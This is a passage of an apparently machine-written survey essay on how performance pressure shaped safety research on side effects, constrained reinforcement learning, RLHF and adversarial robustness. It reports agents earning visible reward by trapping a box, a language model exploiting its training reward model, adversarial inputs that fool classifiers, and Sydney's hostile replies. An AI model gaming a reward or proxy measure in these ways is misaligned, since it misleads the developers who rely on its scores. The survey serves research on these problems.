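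*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017) presents small test environments for eight safety problems, on grids of at most ten squares by ten. In the side-effects environment, the agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 for each step, and a box blocks the shortest route. If the short route takes five steps and traps the box in a corner, while a safe route takes seven, the agent receives 45 for the short route and 43 for the safe one, so it prefers the short route. A performance score hidden from the agent deducts another 10 for trapping the box, giving 35 for the short route and 43 for the safe one. A reviewer who wanted a higher visible reward would therefore select the worse behaviour.

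Leike and colleagues tested two leading algorithms of the time on problems with a visible reward and a hidden score. Both algorithms learned to earn the reward but did badly on the hidden score. The researchers had expected this because neither algorithm had any mechanism for improving the hidden score. The paper contributed the set of problems and promised no gain in reward or speed.

*Penalizing Side Effects using Stepwise Relative Reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2019) proposes penalising an agent for losing access to situations that it could have reached by default. Some earlier penalties also gave an agent a reason to stop other people's irreversible actions, such as eating food. In gridworld tests, the new penalty was the only one that produced the desired behaviour every time. The paper appeared at a workshop rather than a main conference.

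*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) moved the problem to larger grids that follow the rules of Conway's Game of Life, which decide whether each cell lives or dies. Agents had to create or destroy patterns without disturbing others. Side effects fell by 30–50% early in training as the agents learned to concentrate on their task, but later improvements in performance did not make them safer. Safety was therefore clearly separate from capability in this environment, and penalties that reduced side effects also lowered performance.

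Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, reduced that loss of performance. Before each action, their method estimates how well the agent could pursue an unrelated goal after acting and after doing nothing instead, and penalises the difference. They found that a single randomly generated goal was enough and that the penalty "incurs modest overhead".

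### Twelve reviews from one conference

NeurIPS has published its reviews of Turner et al. (2020), Zhang et al. (2020) and a third 2020 paper on side effects. None of the twelve reviewers made a higher reward a condition of acceptance.

The NeurIPS reviews of *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) show that reviewers cared about losing reward. One said the paper's main contribution was the first effective penalty in such a complicated setting "that does not also decrease reward". Another was pleased that the agent avoided side effects while obtaining full reward. Two thought the method wasn't new enough, and one wondered what having 46% of the usual side effects would mean in a realistic setting.

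A reviewer also asked for a comparison with CPO and the Lagrangian methods. Those methods need a cost signal, whereas Turner and colleagues developed theirs for designers who can't specify one. Using the true side-effect score as the cost would have given the constrained methods information that the penalty lacked. The request is a small example of how established baselines can influence research on a somewhat different problem.

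The NeurIPS reviewers of *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (2020) praised its method, FOCOPS, for earning higher reward within the cost limit, but they mostly wanted more information about safety. Three of the four asked for the cost limits to be included in the results tables so that readers could check whether each method had complied. One reviewer wanted to know whether FOCOPS would still earn more reward than competing methods under other limits. Another asked whether it was faster than existing methods and whether it might be less safe.

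The third paper, *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), proposed rewarding an agent for remaining able to carry out possible future tasks. Its NeurIPS reviewers complained about confusing notation, simple rewards and small gridworlds. One doubted that the agent would ever use eggs for breakfast if it might need them later for a cake. None of the reviewers asked for a gain in reward or speed, and according to the meta-review, the authors' reply satisfied them.

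These reviews fit the view that reviewers want proof that a method works without reducing performance too much. But all three papers were accepted, so they can't show how reviewers treat a penalty that makes an agent safer but noticeably reduces its reward. The penalties tried in SafeLife in 2019 would have been a better test.

### Why constrained learning had more follow-up

In 2020, NeurIPS gave ten-minute spotlight talks to both Turner and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues, so the venue does not appear to have favoured constrained learning then. Later benchmarks did favour it. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) lists eight benchmarks for safe reinforcement learning, including itself, and only *AI Safety Gridworlds* is made of gridworlds. It also tests seven methods for handling costs, none of which penalises unlisted side effects. *CRAX* is itself about constrained learning,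 so other researchers might have drawn up a different list. Citation counts could exaggerate the contrast further, since researchers cite a benchmark or baseline whenever they use it, even if they take no ideas from it.

The contrast is what the steering claim would predict, because constrained learning has a reward to improve and a shared limit to meet. Several other explanations are at least as plausible:

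- Gridworlds are far from any product. Tomilin and colleagues describe a general move from two-dimensional grids to simulated robots and camera images, which would have hurt research on side effects even if reviewers had been indifferent to reward.
- The hidden scores are hard to reuse. Leike and colleagues made each one for a single environment and warned that it might not apply to other versions of the same problem.
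- Learning from human judgments offered a rival solution. In slides published by the Future of Life Institute (2019), Victoria Krakovna asked whether measuring side effects was useful at all if agents could learn to avoid them with people's help. She also asked how the methods could scale up.
- Some of the ideas lost a supporter. Turner, in a later note on *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, calls it a "misconception" to think of reward functions as specifying an agent's goals, as his earlier summary had done.

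Company interest doesn't clearly distinguish work on constraints from work on side effects. Achiam and colleagues thanked Siemens for support, and makers of robots and cars have an obvious use for constraints. But research on side effects also had the support of a wealthy company, since *AI Safety Gridworlds* came from DeepMind.

The gridworlds also remain in use. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) reuses five of them and adds written equivalents about work such as database migration and ticket handling. The agent's instructions leave out what is dangerous, so it has to learn this from experience. Agents that do office work may revive interest in harms that nobody thought to list.

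### The limit of 25 in newer tests

Safety-Gymnasium, a 2023 successor to Safety Gym, became the most widely used benchmark of its kind. Tomilin and colleagues built CRAX because such simulators are slow. CRAX runs on graphics processors and reached 25 to 180 times the peak speed of Safety-Gymnasium on three shared tasks. With CRAX, a full set of experiments takes two weeks instead of almost a year. This speeds up research but doesn't make the trained agents more capable.

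CRAX has eight tasks, each at three levels of difficulty, which makes 24 settings. It keeps the limit of 25. In each setting, the method with the highest reward among those below the limit wins. The table shows five of the eight methods.

| Method | How it handles cost | Settings within the limit | Wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Ignores it | 3 | 2 |
| PPO with Lagrangian penalty | Adjusts a penalty up or down | 23 | 2 |
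| CRPO | Switches between raising reward and lowering cost | 14 | 3 |
| FOCOPS | Restricts each change to the policy | 20 | 6 |
| P3O | Increases a penalty after violations | 17 | 8 |

Tomilin and colleagues call P3O and FOCOPS the strongest methods, but P3O exceeded the safety limit in seven settings, while the Lagrangian method exceeded it in only one. When methods are ranked by wins, a violation counts no worse than second place, so an algorithm that ignores safety altogether ties with the one that complies most often. Tomilin and colleagues report both reward and violations, and a developer who needed a dependable method could reasonably choose the Lagrangian one.

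The reward comparisons are also sensitive to tuning and chance. One setting in PPO, the underlying algorithm, controls how far a single update can change the policy. Reducing it from 0.3 to 0.1 raised the rewards of three safe methods on a box-pushing task from between 25 and 34 to about 81, enough to overtake FOCOPS. Because this setting is not part of any safety mechanism, researchers who compare safe methods by reward may be measuring how well PPO was tuned, the problem that Lipton and Steinhardt described in language modelling. With three training runs, the 95% confidence interval extended about 40% either side of the average score, and with five runs about 22%.

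Other recent papers use the same family of tests but different rules. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) checks whether each method meets the limit before comparing rewards, as Ray and colleagues did. *SB-TRPO* (2025) also uses tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, but it aims to meet hard constraints, which are stricter than a budget for violations.

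*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) looks for the best trade-off between reducing cost and keeping reward. On one task it marks down two methods that cut cost by 91%, because they kept only 14% and 20% of the reward. On another it prefers a method with a cost of about 88, more than three times the usual limit. The agents have to infer the constraints from an expert's behaviour, so a fixed limit is less natural.

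A trade-off rule need not favour reward, however. Suppose an agent with no limit earns a reward of 26 at a cost of 80, and researchers score each invented method by adding the percentage of that cost it removes to the percentage of that reward it keeps. Method C, which has the fewest violations, comes first with 158, followed by B with 145. Method A, which won on reward within the limit, comes last with 139.

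## Learning from human feedback: a safety method that became a product method

Unlike constrained reinforcement learning, which starts from a reward that somebody has written down, RLHF is for tasks where nobody can write one. For example, most people can tell which of two summaries is better, but nobody has a formula for a good summary. The method began as research on making AI systems do what people want, and within five years it was part of a commercial product. If the demand for performance gains favors safety methods that also improve capability, RLHF should be the clearest case.

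### From comparisons to a reward

Many later systems follow the recipe used at OpenAI in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The researchers started with GPT-3, which had learned only to continue text, so it could continue an instruction instead of following it. Jan Leike told Kahn (2022), in *OpenAI says its making progress on "The Alignment Problem"*, that GPT-3, when asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, might respond with similar requests, such as one to explain the big bang.

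The method has three stages. In the first, contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the model learned to imitate them.

In the second stage, the contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each prompt. A ranking of *K* answers contains *K*(*K* − 1)/2 comparisons, so nine answers give 36. The researchers then trained another network, the reward model, to give each answer a score that predicts these comparisons. The prediction uses the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula that works much like chess ratings. If two answers have scores *r*₁ and *r*₂, the probability that a person prefers the first is

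*P* = exp(*r*₁) / (exp(*r*₁) + exp(*r*₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*₁ − *r*₂))).

If the reward model scores two answers 2 and 1, it predicts that people will choose the first 73% of the time. If the scores differ by 2 instead of 1, the prediction rises to 88%. Training minimises the average of −log *P*, where *P* is the probability the model gave to the person's actual choice. With scores of 2 and 1, this loss is 0.31 if the person chose the first answer and 1.31 if they chose the second, so surprising choices change the scores more. The contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, which limits how well any reward model could predict their choices.

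This formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score would leave the predictions the same. A reward model can therefore rank answers, but it has no counterpart to the cost limit in constrained learning, which defines when an agent is safe enough.

In the third stage, the reinforcement-learning algorithm PPO adjusts the language model to give answers with high scores. For an answer *y* to a prompt *x*, the model tries to maximise

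*r*(*x*, *y*) − β log(π(*y*|*x*) / π₀(*y*|*x*)),

where π is the probability that the model now gives that answer and π₀ is the probability before this stage. If training has made an answer ten times as likely, the logarithm is 2.3, and with an invented β of 0.1 the answer loses 0.23 from its score. The penalty keeps the model close to the kind of answers that people have judged, because the reward model may be wrong about unfamiliar ones.

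Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) observed this danger in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They split their human comparisons in half and fitted a reward model to each half, then trained a language model against one and used the other as a check. After about 150,000 training samples, the first reward model began to give higher scores than the second. Some of the later improvement therefore appeared only in the scores of the reward model used for training.

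### The 2017 paper and its reviewers

Researchers had for years trained systems to learn rewards from human judgments, but only for simple problems. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) extended the idea to deep neural networks. In one of the paper's examples, a designer wants a robot to scramble an egg. The designer could write a rough reward for this, but the robot might earn it without doing what the designer wanted. The paper connected this problem with wider concerns about AI systems whose objectives differ from people's values.

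The obstacle to learning from human feedback was that an agent may need thousands of hours of experience, and nobody can watch it all. Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of one- to two-second clips of the agent and asked which was better. People had to judge well under 1% of what the agent did.

To measure success, the researchers used simulated robot tasks and Atari games that already had a reward, which they hid from the agent. With 700 comparisons, agents came close to matching ordinary reinforcement learning on all eight robot tasks. Results on seven Atari games were mixed, even with 5,500 human comparisons. The agent never got past the first level of Q*bert. It beat a standard algorithm at the driving game Enduro because people gave it credit for any progress toward overtaking. The researchers also taught a simulated robot to do backflips, for which no reward existed, with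 900 comparisons and less than an hour of human time.

When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start of training, some agents learned the wrong thing. An agent playing Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and its rallies went on indefinitely.

Christiano and colleagues wrote that they aimed to do nearly as well as agents that could see the real reward, "not to outperform" them. Their main numerical gain was low cost. They estimated that an Atari game took about $36 of human labour, compared with $25 of computing. The method also brought a capability gain, since developers could now train agents for tasks that had no reward at all.

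The conference published three reviews of *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, and none of the reviewers mentioned safety in them. One wanted to accept the paper because the problem was important and the method was competitive with learning from the true reward. Another called it a trivial extension of earlier methods. The third found it interesting and sound but hesitated because it seemed incremental.

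None of the reviewers asked for higher task scores, and the third was suspicious of one high score. Agents trained with 1,400 simulated comparisons had done slightly better on the robot tasks than agents trained on the real reward, and this reviewer wanted a more rigorous explanation. The main obstacle was novelty, as Lipton and Steinhardt's account of reviewers would suggest. The good results probably helped because they showed that the method worked. This was easy to show on standard tasks with a known reward, but would not have been easy for a safety method whose success nobody could score.

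### A small model that people preferred

OpenAI next applied the method to language, starting with tasks such as summarising text. Ouyang and colleagues then trained models to follow many kinds of instructions, most of them from customers, and called the models InstructGPT. Contractors preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those from GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. They preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples of following instructions.

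People's preferences between chatbots partly track capability, so they don't measure safety alone. InstructGPT did improve on some safety measures. On tasks that required using only the information provided, it made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It also produced about 25% fewer toxic answers than GPT-3 when told to be respectful. But bias did not improve, and when told to be toxic, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3. The 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT was also slightly less truthful on TruthfulQA than a GPT-3 model of the same size, so people's preference for it over the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 reflected its usefulness.

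The instructions to contractors help explain this mixture. Ouyang and colleagues told contractors to put helpfulness to the user first during training, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final tests, which they say is what they really cared about. The models usually followed instructions even when this could cause harm, which the researchers considered perhaps the models' greatest limitation.

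RLHF also had an alignment tax. Scores fell on two tests of reading comprehension, on French-to-English translation and on HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a passage. Ouyang and colleagues worried that such losses would encourage people to use more capable models that were not aligned. Their remedy was to keep some of the original training going during the third stage. They added a term to the objective,

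γ × the average of log π(*x*) over ordinary text *x*,

which rewards the model for still predicting text from its first training. The coefficient γ sets how much this counts.

This reduced the losses on every dataset and barely changed people's preferences. InstructGPT now did better than GPT-3 on HellaSwag but still did worse on translation and both reading tests. Raising β instead, to keep the model closer to its starting point, lowered the reward considerably and never fully restored the reading scores.

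Kahn reports that testers and OpenAI's early customers much preferred InstructGPT, although it did slightly worse than GPT-3 on some academic benchmarks. A reviewer who required a gain on those benchmarks would have rejected InstructGPT.

### When the tax turns into a bonus

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic had measured the alignment tax of a much milder intervention. They put 14 sample conversations, about 4,600 words in all, before each request. The assistant in these conversations was always polite, helpful and accurate. On two tests of Python programming, the conversations made small models perform worse but noticeably improved models with 13 and 52 billion parameters.

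On a third test, predicting a missing word in a passage, the conversations lowered accuracy slightly at every model size. Changing the format of the test affected accuracy much more. Askell and colleagues warned that stronger interventions might reduce performance more than a prompt does.

Bai and colleagues found a similar pattern for RLHF. It greatly lowered small models' average score across seven tests of knowledge, language and reasoning. It raised the average for the 13- and 52-billion-parameter models when the prompt contained only the question, and left it about the same when the prompt also included solved examples. RLHF also improved the programming of models already trained on code.

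The difference between the two kinds of prompt suggests that RLHF mostly helped the larger models use abilities they already had. Solved examples show a model what the questioner wants, and a model that has learned this from human feedback needs them less. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) likewise says that InstructGPT's training "unlocked" abilities GPT-3 already had, since it used less than 2% of the computing power and data of the original training. This is still a capability gain for users, but it would matter less to someone worried about what the most capable systems could do with expert prompting.

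Size is probably not the whole explanation, because Ouyang and colleagues trained even larger models and still saw performance losses that needed a remedy. The two groups used mostly different tests. Both used HellaSwag, but the losses that remained after OpenAI's remedy were on translation and reading comprehension, which Anthropic's seven tests did not cover. A method can lower scores on one set of benchmarks and raise them on another, so an author who wanted to report a gain would have some freedom to choose benchmarks that showed one.

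The bonus also came from training on two kinds of comparison at once. In one set, people chose the more helpful answer, and in the other, they tried to provoke the model and chose the more harmful answer so that researchers could train against it. A reward model trained on only one set did much worse than chance on the other, though Bai and colleagues reported that larger reward models handled the combination better. Assistants trained only to be helpful were far easier to provoke into harmful answers. A company that wanted only satisfied users could therefore train on the helpfulness comparisons alone and leave out much of the safety.

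### Research plans, customers and conferences

The table sets the main steps beside their publication.

| Date | Step | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| June 2017 | Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind release the method for games and simulated robots | NeurIPS, December 2017 |
| 2019 | OpenAI completes its first RLHF project with language models | A paper the same year |
| January 2021 | OpenAI offers customers an early InstructGPT, trained only to imitate written answers | None yet |
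| January 2022 | InstructGPT with RLHF becomes the default for OpenAI's customers | Preprint in March, NeurIPS at the end of the year |
| April 2022 | Anthropic reports the bonus in larger models | Preprint |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | No research paper |

Commercial demand can't explain why this research began, because OpenAI did not offer developers access to its models until June 2020, three years after the first paper. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) acknowledges that developers overwhelmingly preferred InstructGPT but says that commercial considerations did not originally motivate it. OpenAI has an obvious reason to say this, but the dates are consistent with it.

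Paul Christiano gives a more detailed history in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023). He writes that he first proposed the approach in 2015 and saw it as a foundation for harder work on systems that help people judge answers they could not judge alone, for example by having two AI systems debate. All such schemes need a model to learn from expensive human judgments, and most machine-learning researchers he spoke to before 2017 considered this impractical. Christiano is recalling and defending his own work, but the 2017 paper's emphasis on cost supports his account.

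Conferences also had little to do with the step from research to product. OpenAI made models trained with RLHF the default for its customers about ten months before NeurIPS presented the InstructGPT paper. NeurIPS's acceptance of the 2017 paper may have helped the method spread, but two of that paper's three reviewers thought its contribution was small.

The researchers themselves selected for performance. According to Christiano, a prototype with language models in mid-2017 did not look promising enough to scale up, and OpenAI returned to the idea after language models had improved. Before Anthropic published its RLHF models, Askell and colleagues compared ways of learning from good and bad answers. Learning to rank answers worked much better than imitation when quality came in many degrees, but hardly better when answers were simply right or wrong. Researchers would make such comparisons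 even if no reviewer asked for them, because they need to know what works.

Customers had the most influence after the method existed. They supplied most of the prompts, which determined much of what people judged. The method's success with customers also gave companies a reason to pay for improvements, and training from human feedback was the largest category in the count of company safety papers up to mid-2024. RLHF came from a safety-minded research plan inside a company, and product demand later made it dominant, so pressure from reviewers can't by itself explain its history.

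### Whether the work sped up AI

Some people concerned about AI risk thought that RLHF had made AI more profitable and so brought dangerous systems closer. Christiano defended the research in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, published two months after the release of ChatGPT, which by then had an estimated 100 million monthly users. In the discussion that followed, he and one critic disagreed mainly about what would have happened without RLHF.

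| Question | Christiano | His critic |
|---|---|---|
| Why did ChatGPT succeed? | A better underlying model, a chat interface and free public access | Mostly RLHF, the only substantial difference from GPT-3 |
| What could have replaced RLHF? | Imitation of good conversations, with a very similar effect | Nothing as good, because suitable conversations are hard to produce and give less control over bad answers |
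| Would others have developed it? | Yes, once it mattered commercially | Not soon, since only OpenAI and a company founded by its former staff had done so |
| How much sooner will very advanced AI arrive because of ChatGPT? | One to four weeks | Eight to sixteen weeks |

The last row concerns ChatGPT as a whole. The critic attributed at least half of ChatGPT's effect to RLHF, which would make RLHF's share at least four to eight weeks. Christiano guessed that his own work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, including some on language models generally, had brought powerful AI forward by a few days. These are all personal estimates. The critic started from a guess that ChatGPT had added $10 billion to investment in AI. Christiano found that figure plausible once it was clear that the critic put total investment at $200 billion to $500 billion.

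In the experiments by Ouyang and colleagues, which bear on the second row, people preferred InstructGPT 73.4% of the time to a model of the same size that had only been trained to imitate written answers. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, this corresponds to a score gap of 1.0, and the 85% preference for InstructGPT over GPT-3 corresponds to a gap of 1.7. If the formula holds across all three models, imitation accounted for about two-fifths of the improvement over GPT-3 and RLHF for the rest. That is hard to reconcile with Christiano's claim that imitation works nearly as well as RLHF.

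However, a competitor could have used a better form of imitation. OpenAI trained a later model, text-davinci-002, to imitate the answers that people had rated highest, and used RLHF for its successor, text-davinci-003. Christiano had seen comparisons showing only modest differences between the two. Readers pointed out that the models might also differ in their data or other training. And because text-davinci-002 learned from human ratings, some people would count its training as a form of RLHF. It is easier to imagine developers skipping the reinforcement-learning step than using no ratings at all.

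The critic also used Sydney, the chatbot that Microsoft released with its Bing search engine in early 2023, as a test case. Sydney became notorious for hostile replies, and outsiders guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Without knowing how Microsoft had trained it, the critic concluded that RLHF made the difference between a viable product and an unviable one. Another reader, who did not know either, thought Microsoft had simply used poor data, because Sydney repeated itself in ways that earlier models trained without RLHF did not.

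A second critic argued that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, safety researchers achieved nothing by doing it, and if not, they did harm by making AI more capable. Christiano replied that most research matters because it makes things happen sooner, and that any harm has to be weighed against the benefits. This answers the critic, but developing RLHF a year early gives companies an extra year to sell the products it improves, as well as giving safety researchers an extra year to study its failures.

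The benefit therefore depends on what safety researchers did with the time. Christiano concedes that much of the follow-up work he had planned did not succeed with models of GPT-3's size. Debate and similar methods needed models about a hundred times larger than he had expected before they became interesting. He considers this the best argument that the early work had little impact, since researchers could have let others develop RLHF and meanwhile studied something that worked on smaller models.

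He also argues that holding RLHF back would have hidden how capable models already were, making progress slower at first and more abrupt later. The size of that effect is as uncertain as the others. The dispute leaves little doubt that RLHF advanced capabilities as a side effect, at least by making models more useful, but it does not establish whether RLHF sped up progress by days or months.

### From human judgment to automatic checking

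By 2026, learning from human feedback was an ordinary part of building a language model. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, presents it as the second of two standard steps that turn a text predictor into an assistant. The first step, imitation, used 13,000 examples for InstructGPT and now uses millions for many models, including examples written by other models.

Several successors make the method cheaper. *InstructionCP* (2024) describes three that do without a separately trained reward model. The best known, direct preference optimization (DPO), treats the quantity

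β log(π(*y*|*x*) / π₀(*y*|*x*))

as the answer's score and puts it straight into the Bradley–Terry formula. The language model then learns from the comparisons directly, with no reinforcement-learning stage. Another method, KTO, needs only a label saying whether a single answer is good or bad. *InstructionCP* is about adapting language models to new languages, and it discusses these methods as general tools for training.

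Alignment can still reduce a model's performance on other tasks. In *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025), stronger alignment lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's score on school mathematics from 82% to 66% while raising its TruthfulQA score.

Developers of reasoning models also use reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The program compares the model's answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or runs the model's code against a set of tests. The program gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so developers don't need human judges or a model of the judges' preferences. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, made this approach widely known with its R1 model in January 2025.

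Training on checkable answers is in one respect a return to the time before RLHF. Christiano and colleagues noted in 2017 that reinforcement learning had succeeded mainly where the reward was well specified, and they wanted to extend it to tasks where it was not. Training on checkable answers builds partly on their successors' work, because OpenAI's RLHF researchers had to develop tools for applying reinforcement learning to large language models. But the idea of rewarding a correct answer did not come from safety research, and companies that wanted better mathematics and programming had strong reasons to build such tools themselves.

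Automatic checking also changes which goals are easy to train for. A program can mark thousands of solutions to an equation in seconds, but it can't reliably tell whether medical advice conveys uncertainty honestly. Developers still need people to judge that, or models that imitate people's judgments. Using such models brings the errors that Bai and colleagues found when they trained against one for too long.

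## Robustness research: accuracy lost, accuracy gained and defences that failed

RLHF spread partly because it made models more useful. The leading method for protecting image classifiers from attack lowers their accuracy on ordinary images, so it is a harder test of whether conferences accept safety methods that reduce capability.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model get it wrong. A change to a photograph that is too small for a person to notice can make a classifier give a wrong answer with high confidence. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, calls resistance to such changes a measure of progress "orthogonal to performance". A classifier that beats people on ordinary images can do no better than random guessing on images altered by an attacker.

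### Training against the worst case

Ordinary training adjusts a model's parameters θ to lower its average loss *L*, a number that is large when the model gives the correct label *y* a low probability. Adversarial training, an idea from 2015, lowers the loss on altered images instead. Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it a general mathematical form:

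min over θ of the average over (*x*, *y*) of [ max over δ in Δ of *L*(*x* + δ, *y*; θ) ].

Here *x* is an image, δ is a change to it, and Δ is the set of changes the attacker may make, such as altering each pixel's brightness by at most 3%. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem of finding the most damaging change, and the outer minimum is the defender's problem of finding parameters that perform well despite it.

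Suppose a classifier gives the right label a probability of 90%. The usual loss, −log of that probability, is 0.11, so ordinary training changes the model little. If the most damaging change to the input cuts the probability to 10%, the loss rises to 2.30, and adversarial training tries to reduce this higher loss. This requires a search for a damaging change before every update. With a seven-step search, each update takes about eight times as much computation.

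Madry and colleagues reported that classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, correctly labelled 95.2% of unaltered images after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training. The adversarially trained classifier correctly labelled 45.8% of images under attack. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues then trained separate classifiers against attacks of several strengths.

 

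The table shows the results of Tsipras and colleagues. Each cell gives the figure for ordinary training, followed by the figure for adversarial training. MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits.

| Images | Largest change to a pixel (% of full brightness range) | Accuracy on unaltered images (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 99.3 → 99.4 | 29.5 → 95.1 |
| MNIST | 30 | 99.3 → 97.4 | 0.0 → 89.9 |
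| CIFAR-10 | 0.8 | 92.2 → 89.6 | 1.0 → 69.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.6 | 92.2 → 86.5 | 0.1 → 57.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.1 | 92.2 → 79.6 | 0.0 → 41.9 |

The alignment tax is negligible for digits under a weak attack and almost 13 percentage points for photographs under the strongest attack. Training on an equal mixture of altered and unaltered images mostly trades one kind of accuracy for the other. In the last row, it would give 84.7% accuracy on unaltered images and 37.6% under attack.

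ICLR accepted the paper by Madry and colleagues as a poster in 2018 and the one by Tsipras and colleagues as a poster in 2019. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness*, Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2021) called adversarial training the most widely used technique for resisting strong attacks. Work on attacks and robustness makes up about a quarter of the safety papers at the main conferences. So a safety method that clearly reduces capability passed peer review and became a standard baseline, which is hard to reconcile with a strong form of the steering claim.

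Product demand may have contributed to this success, since Tsipras and colleagues thank Intel and Google for support, as well as the US National Science Foundation and the Sloan Foundation. Adversarial training also raised accuracy under attack from 0% to 42%, a large gain on a test that reviewers could understand immediately. A safety method without such a score might have been less successful.

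Reviewers could also be generous to a defence backed by a mathematical argument. Packt Hub summarised the reviews of another paper on adversarial training, which used a different branch of optimisation theory. The reviewers gave it an average score of 9, although they thought that some of its key claims were inaccurate and that it lacked comparisons with proper baselines.

### Why accuracy fell

Tsipras and colleagues proved that the loss of accuracy is unavoidable in a simple artificial problem. A classifier must predict a label of +1 or −1 from one strong feature that matches the label 95% of the time and many weak features that each correlate very slightly with it.

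Suppose there are 10,000 independent weak features, each following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0.03 in the direction of the label. Any one of them predicts the label correctly only 51% of the time. Their average has the same mean but a standard deviation of 1/√10,000, or 0.01, so it is right 99.9% of the time. A classifier trained for accuracy will therefore rely on the weak features.

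An attacker who can shift every feature by 0.06 can move the weak features' mean from 0.03 to −0.03, and their average then gives the wrong answer 99.9% of the time. The strong feature is always +1 or −1, so a shift of 0.06 hardly changes it.

The trade-off arises when the strong feature and the weak ones disagree. Without an attack, this happens about 5% of the time, and the weak features are nearly always right. A classifier with 99% accuracy is wrong in only 1% of cases, so it can follow the strong feature in at most a fifth of the disagreements. Under attack, the strong feature is right and the weak ones are wrong in 95% of cases. The classifier gets at most a fifth of those right, or 19% overall.

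In general, if the strong feature is right with probability *p* and the classifier's ordinary error rate is at most *e*, its accuracy under attack is at most

*e* × *p* / (1 − *p*).

With *p* = 0.95, a classifier that is 96% accurate on ordinary inputs can be at most 76% accurate under attack. One that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate with or without an attack. If reviewers required 99% ordinary accuracy on this problem, they would exclude every classifier that is more than 20% accurate under attack.

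The proof assumes that no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. That may be false for photographs, since people recognise them well even after most small changes. Tsipras and colleagues reply that a model could still depend on fragile features for some of its accuracy, and would lose that accuracy when robust training removed those features.

Competition for accuracy may itself have made classifiers easier to fool. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, compared 18 ImageNet models and found that the more accurate ones tended to be less robust. One of their fitted curves gives the size of the change needed to fool a model as proportional to

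4.3 × ln(1 − accuracy) + 8.5.

As accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, the size of the change needed to fool a model falls by about half, from 3.3 to 1.6. One possible explanation is that a model has to be sensitive to small details to distinguish similar dog breeds, and an attacker can exploit that sensitivity. The models also differed in design, so this pattern doesn't prove that higher accuracy made them easier to fool.

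### When the loss of accuracy is itself unsafe

A reviewer who objects to lower accuracy may have safety in mind. In the last row of the table, adversarial training lowers accuracy by 12.6 points on unaltered images and raises it by 41.9 points on attacked ones. If a share *q* of images is attacked, the robust classifier makes fewer mistakes overall only when 41.9*q* is greater than 12.6(1 − *q*), or when *q* exceeds 23%. For the weakest attack on CIFAR-10, the threshold is under 4%. These thresholds treat all mistakes as equally bad, but one successful attack on a security system could do more harm than hundreds of random errors.

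Ordinary errors are a greater danger to robots than adversarial attacks. TechTalks' *Adversarial training reduces safety of neural networks in robots* (2021) describes research led by Lechner, at IST Austria, on whether the loss of accuracy is always justified in robotics. Adversarial training made vision models more robust to attack, but it could also introduce new kinds of error in robots that learned with it. A warehouse robot that nobody is attacking would make those errors without benefiting from the robustness, so training that raised its score on this safety metric would leave it less safe.

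### Robustness methods that raised accuracy

From the start, some researchers expected adversarial training to improve ordinary accuracy, because altered images serve as extra training examples and are especially useful as the ones hardest for the model to classify. Tsipras and colleagues found that accuracy did improve when data were scarce, most clearly for handwritten digits. As they added training examples, the benefit shrank and then became a loss.

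In *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (2020), Cihang Xie and colleagues found a way to get the benefit with a full dataset. They reasoned that altered and unaltered images have different statistical properties, and that a network performs worse when it processes both the same way. Their network therefore kept separate internal statistics for each kind during training and used only those for unaltered images afterwards. This raised a leading classifier's accuracy by 0.7 percentage points on ImageNet and by 7 points on a collection of natural photographs chosen because they fool classifiers.

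Developers often train a network on ImageNet and then adapt it to a task with less data. In *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Salman and colleagues (2020) found that adversarially trained networks usually did better than ordinary ones after this adaptation, even though they were less accurate on ImageNet. This fits what Tsipras and colleagues had observed earlier, that robust models rely on features people can recognise, such as edges, while ordinary models respond to patterns that look like noise.

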